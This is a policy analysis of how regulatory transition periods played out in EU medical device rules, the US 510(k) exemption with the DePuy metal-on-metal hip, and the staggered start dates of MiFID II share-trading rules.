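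The new assessment may not fix this completely. Niemiec thinks the regulation will probably make medical AI safer, but points out that the guidance on clinical evidence for software is not binding and does not specifically require testing on independent data. A patient in 2026 may be relying on software that no outside body has assessed, but the gap is narrower than the dates suggest because an assessment would not have guaranteed good evidence.

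*Medical device regulatory challenges in the UK are affecting innovation* (Beddoe-Rosendo, Heaysman and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual-reality tool for planning operations at King's College London. The UK still uses rules based on the old directive, which require a limited outside review of class I devices with a measuring function. Three approved bodies, the UK's equivalent of notified bodies, could have done the review, but none was taking new customers. The team removed the measuring function so that the tool would need no outside review. It did this because of the queue, not to avoid scrutiny. Surgeons and patients stand to gain less from the simplified version, which was still in development in 2023.

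### What counts as a significant change

An old device loses its exemption if its design or intended purpose changes significantly. MDCG 2020-3, guidance that the MDCG published in March 2020 and revised in 2023, explains which changes are significant, mainly through flowcharts. A maker first checks for changes to the intended purpose. Extending it to new patients or uses is significant, but restricting it is not. The maker then works through separate charts for design, software, materials and sterilisation.

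For software, the guidance treats changes to the algorithm, database structure or operating system as significant, as well as new diagnostic features and new ways of presenting data to the user. Correcting errors that pose no safety risk, fixing security vulnerabilities and adjusting the screen's appearance are not significant. A device also keeps its exemption if a design change is part of a corrective action that a national authority has assessed and accepted.

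Under the guidance, a maker can therefore repair a dangerous fault without losing the exemption. Ordinary improvements can still end it, just as they can for a hiring tool under the AI Act. For example, if a program that detects lung nodules misses a few more of them in women than in men, retraining it on better data would probably change the algorithm, and the new version would need a certificate before it could be sold.

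The 2023 amendment eases this by letting the maker apply for certification of the improved version as a substitute and keep selling the old one in the meantime. Hospitals still have to wait a year or two for the improved version.

I know of no study that measures how many improvements makers have postponed for this reason. Such a study would be difficult to design because makers have no reason to announce updates they decided against. The rule also protects patients by stopping makers from gradually rebuilding a device under its old certificate. Legislators had to accept either postponed improvements or gradual redesigns under old certificates. They probably chose correctly for implants and surgical instruments, whose designs change slowly, but this is less clear for software.

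### Shortage prevention or reward for waiting

Defenders of the extension argue that it protected patients. In early 2023, about 21,000 old certificates were due to expire within 17 months, and notified bodies estimated they would need until December 2027 to replace them all. Without a change in the law, makers would have had to stop supplying thousands of devices, some of which hospitals cannot easily replace. Doctors' organisations were already reporting that products were disappearing. In MedTech Europe's survey, more than half of firms planned to cut their product range, and those firms intended to drop a third of their devices.

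Firms did not carry out all of those plans in the period the figures cover. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2022* (2023) counted 18,143 valid old certificates among its members in May 2021. By the end of 2022, makers had cancelled, or notified bodies had withdrawn, 1,167 of them, about 6 per cent. But a maker can stop production without cancelling its certificate, and most certificates still had more than a year to run. A later study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, cited in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, found that more than half of device companies had reduced their range, so the threat was real, though its size is uncertain.

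On a critical reading, the extension put makers that met the deadline at a disadvantage. They paid for an assessment on time, then competed until 2027 or 2028 with firms that had not. In the first section's invented example, testing and paperwork cost €200,000. A firm that can delay that payment from May 2024 to December 2028 saves about €53,000 at 7 per cent interest, and a firm that stops selling the device before then may save most of the €200,000. Firms that believed the June 2022 warning lost money as a result, which will make the next warning less credible.

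The pattern has repeated with diagnostic tests, such as those for blood groups or infections, which have their own regulation from 2017. Legislators extended its transition in January 2022. In November 2023 the MDCG urged makers of the riskiest tests to hurry, because their transition would end in May 2025. In 2024 legislators extended it again, to the end of 2027 for those tests and to 2028 and 2029 for others.

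Both readings fit the numbers because they describe different groups of makers. A small firm that no notified body would accept was not delaying by choice, while a large firm that renewed its certificates in 2021 and applied in spring 2024 probably was. By 2023 legislators could no longer tell the two groups apart, and keeping the deadline would have hurt patients in either case. I think they were right to extend it at that point. The earlier mistake was to set a final deadline with no intermediate one, which let a maker do nothing for six years, until 2023, without breaking a rule.

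The application deadline of May 2024 fixed that, and it is the part of the amendment that visibly changed what makers did. A similar condition set in 2017, with applications due by 2021, for example, would have shown which firms were trying to comply and revealed the shortage of assessors two years sooner. But it would have required notified bodies able to accept the applications, and in 2021 there were only about 25.

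### The reform under negotiation

The Commission proposed a broader revision of the device rules in December 2025. BVMed (2025), a German industry association that surveyed manufacturers to gather evidence for a revision, describes the aims as competitiveness, innovation and patient safety under proportionate rules. The proposal would abolish the five-year limit on certificates, so notified bodies would review devices periodically instead of recertifying them every five years. It would also relax Rule 11 and return some software to the lowest class.

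Parliament and the Council must both agree to the proposal, which does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. But it already affects device makers' incentives. A firm that declared its own software compliant in 2021 can sell it until the end of 2028. If legislators relax Rule 11 before then, the firm may never need the notified body it applied to in 2024, so it has little reason to hurry the assessment.

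## US medical devices after 1976: sold for decades before full review

The EU moved its deadlines for old medical devices three times, but each version of the law had an end date. In the United States, Congress gave makers of many high-risk devices a legacy exemption in 1976 with no end date. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took until 2019 to deal with the last of the exempt device types. Until then, manufacturers could also use the exemption for new products, including an artificial hip that led to repeat surgery for about one in eight patients within five years.

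### What Congress exempted

Before 1976, makers could generally sell a medical device without any FDA review. The Medical Device Amendments, enacted on 28 May 1976, created three risk classes. Tongue depressors are in class I, powered bone drills in class II, and pacemakers in class III. A class III device needs premarket approval, which requires its maker to give the FDA evidence, usually including clinical data, that the device is reasonably safe and effective.

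In a talk recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010), Peter Barton Hutt, a former chief counsel of the FDA, described products already on sale as an inherent problem for any law that requires approval before sale. Congress let class III device types that were on the market before the 1976 Amendments stay there until the FDA called for approval applications for each type.

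Under the statutory text reproduced by the LSU Law Center, this exemption ends 30 months after the FDA places the device type in class III or 90 days after the FDA issues a rule calling for applications, whichever is later. If the FDA never issues the rule, the exemption never ends, even after the 30 months have passed.

### How new devices inherited the exemption

Any device that was new after May 1976 went into class III automatically. Without another rule, firms with an old product could have kept selling it while every competitor had to run clinical studies. Congress avoided this with the 510(k) route, named after a section of the device law. A maker notifies the FDA 90 days before it intends to sell a device and must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, meaning a device that is lawfully on the market and does not need approval. If the predicate belongs to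 an exempt class III type, the new device is exempt too.

To be equivalent, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or the maker must submit data showing that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different safety questions. Equivalence is therefore evidence of safety and effectiveness only if the predicate is itself safe and effective, which the FDA may never have assessed.

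A predicate can itself have been cleared through 510(k). *Medical Devices* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, notes that the FDA could compare a device submitted in 2008 with the twentieth iteration of a pre-1976 device type. Small changes can therefore add up to a device that has little in common with the first. The AI Act's single-unit rule exempts only later copies of an unchanged system, whereas 510(k) exempted newly designed products from full review.

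A device maker can cite a predicate even if the predicate's manufacturer has withdrawn it. Jeffrey Shuren, who headed the FDA's device centre, said in 2012 that the agency had to accept such a predicate unless the FDA or a court had ordered it off the market, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013).

*Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong* (O'Reilly, 2019), written by someone who worked on the 1976 text, describes equivalence as a "temporary bridge". But firms had a financial reason to keep using it. According to GAO, the standard FDA fee in fiscal year 2009 was $3,693 for a 510(k) submission and $200,725 for an approval application, not including the cost of a clinical study.

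### The deadlines of 1990

According to FDA's *515 Program Initiative*, the agency started with over 170 class III device types on the 510(k) route. By the late 1980s it had still not called for applications for many of them, so Congress tried to speed up the process with the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990. For each remaining type, the FDA had until 1 December 1995 to collect safety data and decide whether to keep it in class III or move it to a lower class. The agency then had 12 months to set a schedule for calling for applications.

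Congress had therefore set deadlines for sorting the devices and for writing a timetable, but none for the approvals themselves. Missing those deadlines had no consequence for manufacturers, whose devices stayed on sale.

In 1994 the FDA divided 117 types into groups. GAO checked what had become of them by October 2008:

| FDA's view of the types in 1994 | Types | Moved to a lower class | Approval now required | Still on the 510(k) route |
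|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreasonably high risk to public health | 15 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Likely to need approval, but less urgent | 27 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Good candidates for a lower class | 31 | 23 | 1 | 7 |
| Hardly used any more | 44 | 4 | 39 | 1 |
| Total | 117 | 45 | 53 | 19 |

The FDA had dealt with most of the list, but 39 of the 53 device types for which it required approval were hardly used. Such requirements are easy to issue, presumably because few firms object and few submit applications for the agency to review. Four of the 15 types that most worried the FDA were still on the short route.

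Many new products still came from these leftover device types. In fiscal years 2003 to 2007, more than 25 years after the Amendments, the FDA cleared 228 class III devices through the shorter 510(k) route and granted 170 original approvals through the full review Congress had designed for high-risk devices. The FDA's database flagged two-thirds of the 228 as implantable, life-sustaining or otherwise of significant risk.

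GAO asked when the FDA would finish, and officials gave no date. The consumer group Public Citizen concluded that the task was a low priority for the agency. But in late 2009 the FDA started a programme for the last 26 device types, and in 2012 Congress let it act by administrative order instead of a full rulemaking. FDA's *515 Project Status* shows that the agency kept ten types in class III, moved ten to a lower class and split six between classes according to their use or technology. The agency made the last decision in 2019, 24 years after the deadline for classifying them.

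### The metal-on-metal hip

In a metal-on-metal hip, a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. These hips were on sale before 1976. In 1982, a panel of outside experts advised that performance standards would be enough to control their risks. The FDA disagreed because it had too little evidence, and put the hips in class III in 1987 (Federal Register, 2013). The 30 months ran out in 1990. After that, the exemption continued only because the FDA had not called for applications.

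Metal-on-metal hips were among the 15 most worrying device types in 1994, and the FDA planned to propose an approval requirement by 1996. Instead, in 2001 it asked a new panel whether to move them to a lower class, and the panel voted five to two against. The FDA rejected a petition for reclassification in 2002 and received another in 2005, which it was still considering in October 2008. The hips kept their exemption while a petition was pending, and a petition costs far less than a clinical trial, but there is no evidence that anyone filed one just to gain time. The agency cleared 20 more submissions for these hips in fiscal years 2003 to 2007.

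The best-known example is the ASR XL, made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. It first got 510(k) clearance in 2005, according to RAPS (2013). In July 2008 the FDA cleared a version with larger heads, 57 to 63 millimetres across, again without a clinical study. ICIJ's *Device Recall DePuy ASR XL Acetabular Cup System*, an entry in a database run by investigative journalists, shows that DePuy had described this version as a "line extension".

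*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the 2008 version of DePuy's implant back through 95 devices over more than five decades. The implant combined a porous surface for bone to grow into, a metal ball moving against a metal cup, and very large heads. DePuy compared each feature with different older devices, none of which had all three. For the large heads, some of these older devices were partial hip replacements, in which the metal ball moves against the patient's own cartilage rather than a metal cup.

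For the metal-on-metal joint, the chain ended at three hip implants from before 1976, the McKee–Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Surgeons had long since stopped using all three because they needed replacing much more often than other hips. So the FDA had cleared a new hip partly because it resembled designs that had already failed.

In September 2008, two months after the clearance, Australia's joint registry reported a high rate of repeat surgery for the ASR XL. Between nine months and a year after the operation, patients were 2.6 times as likely to need repeat surgery as those with other conventional total hips. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the five-year rate at about 13 per cent, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the product in Australia in 2009, citing declining demand, and recalled it worldwide in August 2010.

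Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, but that depends on how long it ran. Few hips of any kind fail in the first year, so a short trial with a few hundred patients could easily have missed the difference. At the registry's rates, a trial with 200 patients in each group and five years of follow-up would have had about 26 repeat operations with the ASR XL and about six with other hips, a difference that would have been hard to overlook.

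The American exemption cannot be the whole explanation, because Australian and British surgeons also implanted the ASR XL under their own countries' rules. But full review seems to have made a difference in the United States. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the FDA had refused in 2009 to approve DePuy's ASR resurfacing implant, a related product that caps the thigh bone instead of replacing its head. Unlike the ASR XL, the resurfacing implant needed full approval.

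In January 2013 the FDA proposed requiring approval for metal-on-metal total hips, and it issued the final order in February 2016. FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016) gave makers until 18 May 2016 to apply, ten days short of forty years after the Amendments. The agency had expected seven applications. According to FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant Systems*, it has approved no metal-on-metal total hips, and nobody may now market them in the United States. Two metal-on-metal resurfacing systems have full approval, so makers could produce the evidence for a closely related device.

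Patients injured by a device cleared through 510(k) could at least sue. According to the FDA's 2016 order, the Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over such a device in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), but blocked them over a fully approved device in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) because the FDA had already imposed detailed requirements on it. DePuy faced nearly 10,000 lawsuits by January 2013. Using 510(k) therefore saved a firm money before the sale but left it at greater risk of paying damages afterwards.

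### Speed, cost and recalls

Device makers' associations told GAO that 510(k) is a rigorous process and lets the FDA ask for whatever information it needs. The FDA turned down 29 per cent of class III submissions, compared with 3 per cent for the lower classes, so clearance was not automatic for risky products. The 510(k) route is also much quicker. The FDA aimed to decide 90 per cent of submissions within 90 days, but only 60 per cent of original approval applications within 180. Most cleared devices differ little from their predicates, and a new clinical study for each would cost a lot and probably reveal little.

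Each side also cites recalls. In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011), Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen studied the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009. Eighty of the devices, or 71 per cent, had come through 510(k), and 21 had full approval. The law professor Ralph Hall told Congress that year that more than 99 per cent of 510(k) submissions had not led to such a recall.

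Both figures can be right, because far more devices go through the 510(k) route. In GAO's data, 31 per cent of the roughly 50,000 devices that makers had listed with the FDA came through 510(k) and 1 per cent through full approval, so about one in 200 of the 510(k) devices had a serious recall, against perhaps one in 25 of the approved ones. Recall counts cannot show which route is safer, because full approval covers products such as heart valves, whose faults can kill.

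Counting only the most serious recalls would also miss some important failures. The FDA grades recalls as well as devices, with class 1 as the most serious recall grade. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) puts the DePuy hip recall in class 2, the middle grade, so such a count would leave out the device that critics of 510(k) mention most often.

Joint registries are more informative because they follow patients. In Australia, 6.3 per cent of metal-on-metal hips needed repeat surgery within seven years, compared with 3.7 to 4.2 per cent for other materials. But many of the better hips had also reached American patients through 510(k). The registry figures are good evidence against leaving a poorly understood class III device on the 510(k) route, but much weaker evidence against using it for ordinary devices.

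An Institute of Medicine committee that advised the FDA was more critical. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) notes that Congress had meant 510(k) to be a "short-term expedient". The committee concluded that the route could not reliably screen even class II devices for safety and that the FDA should replace it, according to Medical Xpress' *FDA should invest in developing a new medical device clearance process* (2011). The committee did not call the devices on the market unsafe, but objected that the legal test is whether a device resembles an older one, not whether it works. The FDA has kept the route.

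Redberg, one of the researchers who traced the hip implant back through earlier devices, wants randomised trials for high-risk devices. She warns in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that even full approval does not always involve such a trial.

### An exemption without an end date

The EU's legislators had to vote to extend the old device certificates, and could attach conditions when they did. Congress never had to extend the American exemption, which lasted until the FDA acted. Manufacturers could launch under the exemption in any year until then, so they had no reason to rush products out before a cut-off.

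There was a case for leaving the date open. In 1976 nobody knew which of the old types belonged in class III, and the FDA later moved 45 of the 117 types on its 1994 list to a lower class. Requiring full approval for those 45 would have wasted money and strained the agency, which estimated in 2005 that reviewing an approval application cost it about $870,000, against $18,200 for a 510(k) submission. If every exemption had lapsed in 1995, hospitals might have lost products they needed, such as some heart pumps.

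That argument is weaker for metal-on-metal hips, which the FDA had put in class III in 1987 and said posed an unreasonably high risk in 1994. Congress could have ended the exemption on a fixed date for device types that the FDA had already classified, and let the agency extend it for devices that patients could not do without. The FDA would then have had to justify each delay.

Calling for applications did not always lead to full review. In 1995 the FDA required applications for cranial electrotherapy stimulators, which pass a weak current through the head. It revoked the requirement two years later, and makers went on using the 510(k) route. These stimulators were the last type on the list, and the FDA settled their classification in 2019.

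## MiFID II: trading rules that started on different dates

If firms exploit the interval between two start dates, it should be visible in share trading, because traders can switch from one kind of trading to another overnight and regulators collect monthly figures on where they trade. A late start date also leaves no exempt products behind, since each trade is over in a moment and the next one falls under whatever rules apply that day. A medical device that reached the market before a cut-off, by contrast, could stay there for years under the old rules.

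The European Union passed its second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, MiFID II, in 2014, together with a regulation that contains many of the trading rules. The first directive, from 2007, had let new platforms compete with national stock exchanges. Legislators later worried that too much trading was hidden from other investors, and they wanted to move it back to venues that publish their prices.

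### Where shares trade

In lit trading, everyone can see the prices and quantities that others offer on an exchange's order book. In dark trading, offers stay hidden and only completed trades become public. Investors use dark trading mainly for large orders. If a pension fund openly offers half a million shares, the price will probably fall before it has sold them all. Many dark pools trade at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices on the exchange, so they depend on enough people still trading openly to set a sensible price.

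A broker crossing network was a bank's in-house system for matching its clients' buy and sell orders with each other. It was not legally a trading venue, so the bank did not have to publish orders or admit outsiders. A systematic internaliser also trades outside venues, but it trades with its clients on its own account. Most internalisers are banks, and some are high-frequency trading firms. They must publish firm quotes for frequently traded shares, but only for small amounts.

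Exchanges have long held auctions to set opening and closing prices. A newer kind of periodic auction, the frequent batch auction, lasts only milliseconds. It starts when an order arrives or when two orders could match, and the system then executes as many orders as possible at a single price. Most of these auctions legally count as transparent, but outsiders see little before an auction starts.

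### The year's delay and the dates after it

MiFID II was meant to apply from 3 January 2017. In February 2016 the Commission proposed a delay because the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, had to collect data from about 300 trading venues on some 15 million financial instruments. ESMA had warned that neither authorities nor firms would have their systems ready. Legislators agreed to the delay, and the rules started on 3 January 2018 (Reuters, *EU regulator delays trading caps new MiFID setback*, 2018).

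The gaps between rules came from the new timetable itself, from missing data and from an omission in the 2014 text. The delay created none, because it moved the whole package.

| Started on 3 January 2018 | Started later | Date | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of crossing networks outside authorised venues | Compulsory test for internalisers | 1 September 2018 | 8 months |
| Reporting of dark trading | Cap on dark trading | 12 March 2018 | 10 weeks |
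| Minimum price steps on trading venues | Minimum price steps for all internaliser prices | 26 June 2020 | Almost 30 months |
| Reports that identify corporate clients by a code | End of the relief for clients without a code | July 2018 | 6 months |

### Crossing networks and the test for internalisers

Since January 2018, investment firms have had to trade listed shares on a trading venue or with a systematic internaliser, according to Markets Media's *AMF assesses role of SIs on French market*. The law exempts occasional trades and technical ones that don't help set the price. A bank could keep its crossing network only if it was authorised to run it as a venue.

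MiFID II also introduced a numerical test of whether a bank was an internaliser. One threshold was 0.4 per cent of all EU trades in a given share, so no bank could run the test until it knew the EU total. ESMA needed several months of reports under the new law to calculate that total. Under its timetable, reproduced in Wired-Gov's *ESMA prepares for MIFID II Systematic Internaliser regime* (2016), ESMA would publish the totals by 1 August 2018 and firms would complete their first test by 1 September.

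For eight months, a bank could trade against its clients outside venues, call the trades occasional and publish no quotes, and nobody had the figures to run the test. But the duty to use venues or internalisers limited this, because a bank with regular client business in shares needed internaliser status to continue lawfully, whatever the test might later show. Firms could opt in early, according to The TRADE's *Off-order book trades exempt from systematic internaliser assessments*, and some were building systems to do so from January.

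*DVC mechanism*, an ESMA working paper (Guagliano, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2020), gives the distribution of EU share trading shortly after the start and again a month after the test. Over-the-counter trading here means trading by private agreement, outside both venues and internalisers.

| Share of EU volume, per cent | January 2018 | October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Lit trading | 56.0 | 66.1 |
| Over the counter | 30.5 | 16.7 |
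| Systematic internalisers | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Large orders exempt from advance publication | 4.3 | 8.9 |
| Other dark trading | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Frequent batch auctions | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The number of registered internalisers for all kinds of instrument rose from 104 to 164 during 2018, but the proportion of equity trading they handled did not change. If many banks had been acting as unregistered internalisers until September, the test should have raised that proportion. But the test did not cover every share at first. The August data covered 9,173 shares and similar instruments, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *MiFID II* (2018), and the next release, in October, covered 17,999. ESMA postponed the data for derivatives to February 2019.

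The fall in over-the-counter trading is weak evidence that the new law succeeded, because January was the first month of a new reporting system and its figures are the least reliable. ESMA (2020) reviewed the first two years and found no significant change in the shares of trading on venues, through internalisers and over the counter.

Other early figures were further off. In the first months of 2018, commercial data providers put internalisers at more than 30 per cent of trading in French shares, which suggested that banks had relabelled the business of their crossing networks, and much else, as internalisation. Lucas (2020), in *Quantifying Systematic Internalisers' Activity*, a study for the French markets regulator, reports that the estimate fell to between 15 and 20 per cent after the authorities clarified how firms should report trades. Excluding technical trades and transfers within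 banking groups, which that estimate still included, internalisers had 8 to 10 per cent of the market in early 2020, less than a third of the first estimate. The providers' 30 per cent and ESMA's 3.7 per cent for January 2018 may partly reflect the same trades under different labels, but nobody appears to have reconciled the two figures.

The crossing networks' own business is harder to trace. Statistics before 2018 generally counted it as over-the-counter trading, without a separate label, so researchers cannot follow it into the new categories. Internalisers took over at least some of the networks' clients. Lucas counts 36 internalisers active in French shares in early 2020. Investment banks owned 28 of them, which mostly handled trades above €200,000. The other eight were high-frequency traders, which had 24 per cent of the internalisers' volume, mostly in small trades.

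Regulators dealt with one likely way around the ban before it started. In early 2017 ESMA warned the Commission that banks might link their internalisers to other firms and pass client trades through to them, rebuilding the crossing networks. That August the Commission adopted a rule that trades under such arrangements do not count as dealing on a firm's own account if the firm takes no real risk.

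A more lasting weakness was how little internalisers had to publish. The law required public quotes for at least a tenth of a standard size, which was €1,000 for nearly all the French shares Lucas studied. The Paris exchange offered about €40,000 at its best price. Only 22 per cent of the internalisers' daytime volume traded at publicly quoted prices and sizes, which was 1.4 per cent of all trading in those shares. An earlier test would not have changed this, because the banks that passed it would have had to publish just as little.

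ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR Review Report* (2020) recommended raising the minimum quote to the full standard size. Stricter quoting duties came later, in a package that, according to Global Trading's *ESMA transparency changes set to backfire, SIs say*, also made internaliser status opt-in. Legislators abolished the numerical test in September 2025. ESMA's *Call for evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (2026) shows that trades small enough to need public quotes made up only 10 per cent of internalisers' turnover in 2025.

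Trade associations still disagree about whether the law made trading more transparent. FESE (2020), which represents exchanges, calculates that the share of trading in 600 large European companies that took place on lit order books fell from 41 per cent in January 2018 to 33 per cent in June 2020. AFME's *Understanding the Liquidity Landscape in European Equity Markets* (2020) reports that 81 per cent of trading took place on venues in the first half of 2020. AFME represents banks, and its figure includes auctions and dark pools but leaves out trades that no other investor could have joined. Each association chose the measure that suits its members, but neither measure gives evidence that the eight months had an effect.

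### The cap on dark trading

The law limited the most common kinds of dark trading in a share to 4 per cent on any one venue and 8 per cent across the EU, both as a share of all EU trading in it over the previous twelve months. If dark trading exceeded a limit, national authorities had to suspend it in that share for six months. Very large orders did not count towards the limits.

ESMA was due to publish the first calculations on 12 January 2018 but postponed them three days before because the data were too poor and incomplete (ESMA, 2018). Markets Media's *Auctions blocks rise dark cap delay* reports that ESMA had expected figures for about 30,000 instruments and had complete ones for about 650, most of them rarely traded. It could therefore calculate the cap for only about 2 per cent of instruments, although legislators had already postponed the whole law by a year so that the data systems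 would be ready.

ESMA blamed the trading venues for the volume cap delay. Only three-quarters of them had sent anything. WatersTechnology's *Venues Deny Esma Accusations over Volume Cap Delay* reports that the venues denied responsibility. ESMA acknowledged that the venues had had little time.

The first suspensions began on 12 March and covered 755 instruments. These included 35 per cent of the instruments ESMA classed as liquid, according to a commentator in A-Team Insight who had expected the cap to affect only a few. ESMA had first meant to apply the cap in full from January, but Barnes's *Dark trading limits to apply from March after reporting failures* confirmed that it did not do so retroactively.

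The postponement gave dark pools about eight more weeks of business, but no advantage that firms could carry forward. The suspensions still lasted the full six months, and trades in those weeks counted towards the twelve-month total, which made a later suspension slightly more likely.

Because the cap started ten weeks after the other new rules, Guagliano and colleagues could separate its effect from theirs. They compared shares under suspension from March to September with shares that were never suspended. The percentages below cover trading on venues and exclude very large orders.

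| | January 2018 | August 2018 | End of September 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 608 suspended shares: dark trading under the cap | Over 8 | 0 | Almost 4 |
| 608 suspended shares: frequent batch auctions | 0.7 | Over 4 | 3 |
| 20,340 other shares: dark trading under the cap | About 4 | About 4 | About 4 |
| 20,340 other shares: frequent batch auctions | Under 0.4 | Up slightly | About 1.3 |

Auctions absorbed up to about two-fifths of the dark trading that the suspensions displaced. When the suspensions ended in September, dark trading immediately returned to about half its earlier level, and auctions lost some of the trading they had gained. Traders evidently moved because of the cap, and did so when it began to restrict dark trading.

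The rest is harder to trace. Guagliano and colleagues estimate that lit turnover in suspended shares rose by about 10 per cent relative to the others, and that the difference between buying and selling prices narrowed. The turnover estimate looks high, because dark trading was only about 8 per cent of venue volume in these shares. Even if all of it had moved to the lit market, lit turnover would have risen by about 9 per cent, and much of it went to auctions instead. Some of the extra trades may have come from outside the venues. Over a shorter, 20-day window, they found no significant change in turnover, and they advise readers to trust the direction of their results more than the size. They also cite a 2019 study by Johann and others, which found that most of the displaced trading went to close substitutes, such as internalisers and periodic auctions, and that lit trading gained only slightly.

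Periodic auctions were also growing for other reasons. Their market share more than tripled even in stocks that were not suspended under the cap, though from a tiny base. WatersTechnology's *Dark Trading Caps Not Responsible for Periodic Auction Growth, Study Finds* reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) concluded in June 2018 that the cap could not be the sole cause.

The cap also had gaps unrelated to its start date. When authorities suspended dark trading in a share on one venue, that trading moved to other dark pools and pushed the share over the EU-wide limit, so in 2020 ESMA proposed dropping the single-venue limit. ESMA had also decided in 2016 that the cap needed a full twelve months of data, so it did not apply to newly listed shares in their first year. ESMA suggested ending this exemption in its 2020 consultation but kept it after most respondents objected.

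ESMA took longer over the auctions. It asked for evidence in November 2018, reported in June 2019 and issued an opinion in October 2019 on how much auctions must reveal in advance and how they set prices. Because the opinion was not binding, ESMA announced in its 2020 review a separate definition of the auctions with its own transparency rules, partly to stop traders using them to avoid the cap. By 2025 auctions accounted for 6.2 per cent of trading in European shares, twice their share in 2022. In April 2026 ESMA was again asking market participants whether auctions needed new rules.

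Legislators replaced the double cap in October 2025 with a single EU-wide limit of 7 per cent and three-month suspensions. This time ESMA had its data and no interval separated related rules, but trading again moved to auctions. In the 355 instruments of the first suspension, auction volume rose, mainly on a platform whose owner, Cboe, also runs the largest dark pool by volume. ESMA calls this a preliminary sign that Cboe may be sweeping dark orders into its auctions. The repetition is good evidence that auctions grow because the cap doesn't cover them, and that the ten-week interval in 2018 only postponed the move.

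### Price steps for venues but not for internalisers

Share prices move in minimum steps called tick sizes. MiFID II set common tick sizes for trading venues from January 2018. Without them, a trader could jump the queue by offering a negligibly better price. The 2014 text did not apply these tick sizes to systematic internalisers.

Suppose the step for a share is one cent, and the best available prices on the exchange are €20.00 for someone selling and €20.01 for someone buying. An internaliser could sell at €20.009 and advertise a better price than the exchange while giving up only €1 on a thousand shares. To compete, a seller on the exchange would have to drop to €20.00 and give up €10. Investors who trade with the internaliser get a slightly better deal, but fewer orders reach the exchange, whose prices are the benchmark for that deal.

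ESMA noticed the problem before the law applied. Its October 2017 guidance accepted price improvements by internalisers only if they were "meaningful" and reflected the venues' price steps (quoted in *Tick size regime*). ESMA also consulted on changing the technical rules because it was concerned that share trading would leave the venues (McFarlane, *Threat of tick-size wars prompts ESMA rethink*). Investment professionals at the CFA Institute (2018) wanted firmer wording to stop internalisers from offering nominal improvements only to exploit their freedom. A Finextra blog post, *MiFID II quick fixes*, objected that MiFID II was a delicate political compromise and that firms couldn't invest in new systems while regulators changed details at the last minute.

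ESMA sent its draft to the Commission in March 2018. In August the Commission replied that it would accept the draft only with a narrower scope, according to an ESMA opinion on regalert.today. The version the Commission adopted in December applied the steps to internalisers' quotes for standard sizes but not to larger orders. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Capital Markets Union* describes this version as putting firms and venues under the same rules.

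That repair covered the quotes internalisers published but not the prices at which they traded. In September 2019 Lucas found that all but one of the internalisers in French shares kept to the steps in their public quotes, but only 31 per cent of their volume traded at the price they were quoting at the time. In early 2020, 40 per cent of their volume traded at prices the steps would have forbidden. One of the largest high-frequency internalisers mostly improved prices by a tenth of a step.

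Legislators then put the full rule into a 2019 regulation on investment firms. According to the text on Better Regulation, internalisers' quotes, improved prices and final prices must all follow the steps, except when internalisers match very large orders at the midpoint. The rule was due to apply from 26 March 2020, but as the pandemic hit the markets, ESMA asked national regulators not to prioritise enforcement until 26 June.

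Almost thirty months passed between the start dates of the two sets of price steps, by far the longest interval in MiFID II. Nobody had planned it as a transition. In January 2018 the law set no future date for internalisers, and the interval ended only because legislators later changed the scope.

Internalisers clearly used this freedom, but it is hard to tell how much trading they won with it. ESMA's later figures show a lower share, 5.4 per cent on average in 2022, which would fit a loss of business after June 2020. But those figures cover a different set of countries, without the UK, so they can't be compared directly with the French ones. Euronext, the exchange operator that had pressed for the change, had an obvious interest in finding a large effect.

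A better clue is the opposite change, a 2024 amendment that allowed internalisers to match orders of any size at the midpoint, even between steps, while venues may do so only for large orders. Internalisers' share had risen to 8.9 per cent by 2025, and ESMA thinks the looser rule may be one reason. A few internalisers now execute up to 60 per cent of their trades between steps. Here too, no rule was due to take effect later. If the amendment did move trading, the cause was a difference in scope that legislators chose.

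Venues have since gained some of the same freedom. Every frequent batch auction executes at least 40 per cent of its trades between price steps. In 2026 ESMA decided to withdraw its guidance that these auctions must follow the steps, because the 2024 amendment had made it unclear whether they had to.

### Six months' relief on identifiers

Regulators use reports of individual trades to look for insider dealing and manipulation, so they need to know who is behind each order. From January 2018, firms had to identify every company they traded for by its legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that a company obtains from an accredited issuer. Under this rule, known in the industry as "no LEI, no trade", an investment firm could not lawfully execute a trade for a company that had no code.

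By late 2017 many companies still had no code. On 20 December, two weeks before the rules took effect, ESMA announced a six-month grace period. An investment firm could trade for a client without a code if it first collected the documents it needed to apply for one on the client's behalf. For companies from outside the EU that had no code, trading venues could report their own code instead. The FCA said in its response that it had to change an automatic check in its reporting system that would otherwise have rejected the reports.

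The relief benefited late clients but not those that had paid for a code on time. The advantage was small, since a code costs little and takes days to obtain. The relief caused a bigger problem for regulators, who found it harder to recognise the same company in different brokers' reports until its code arrived.

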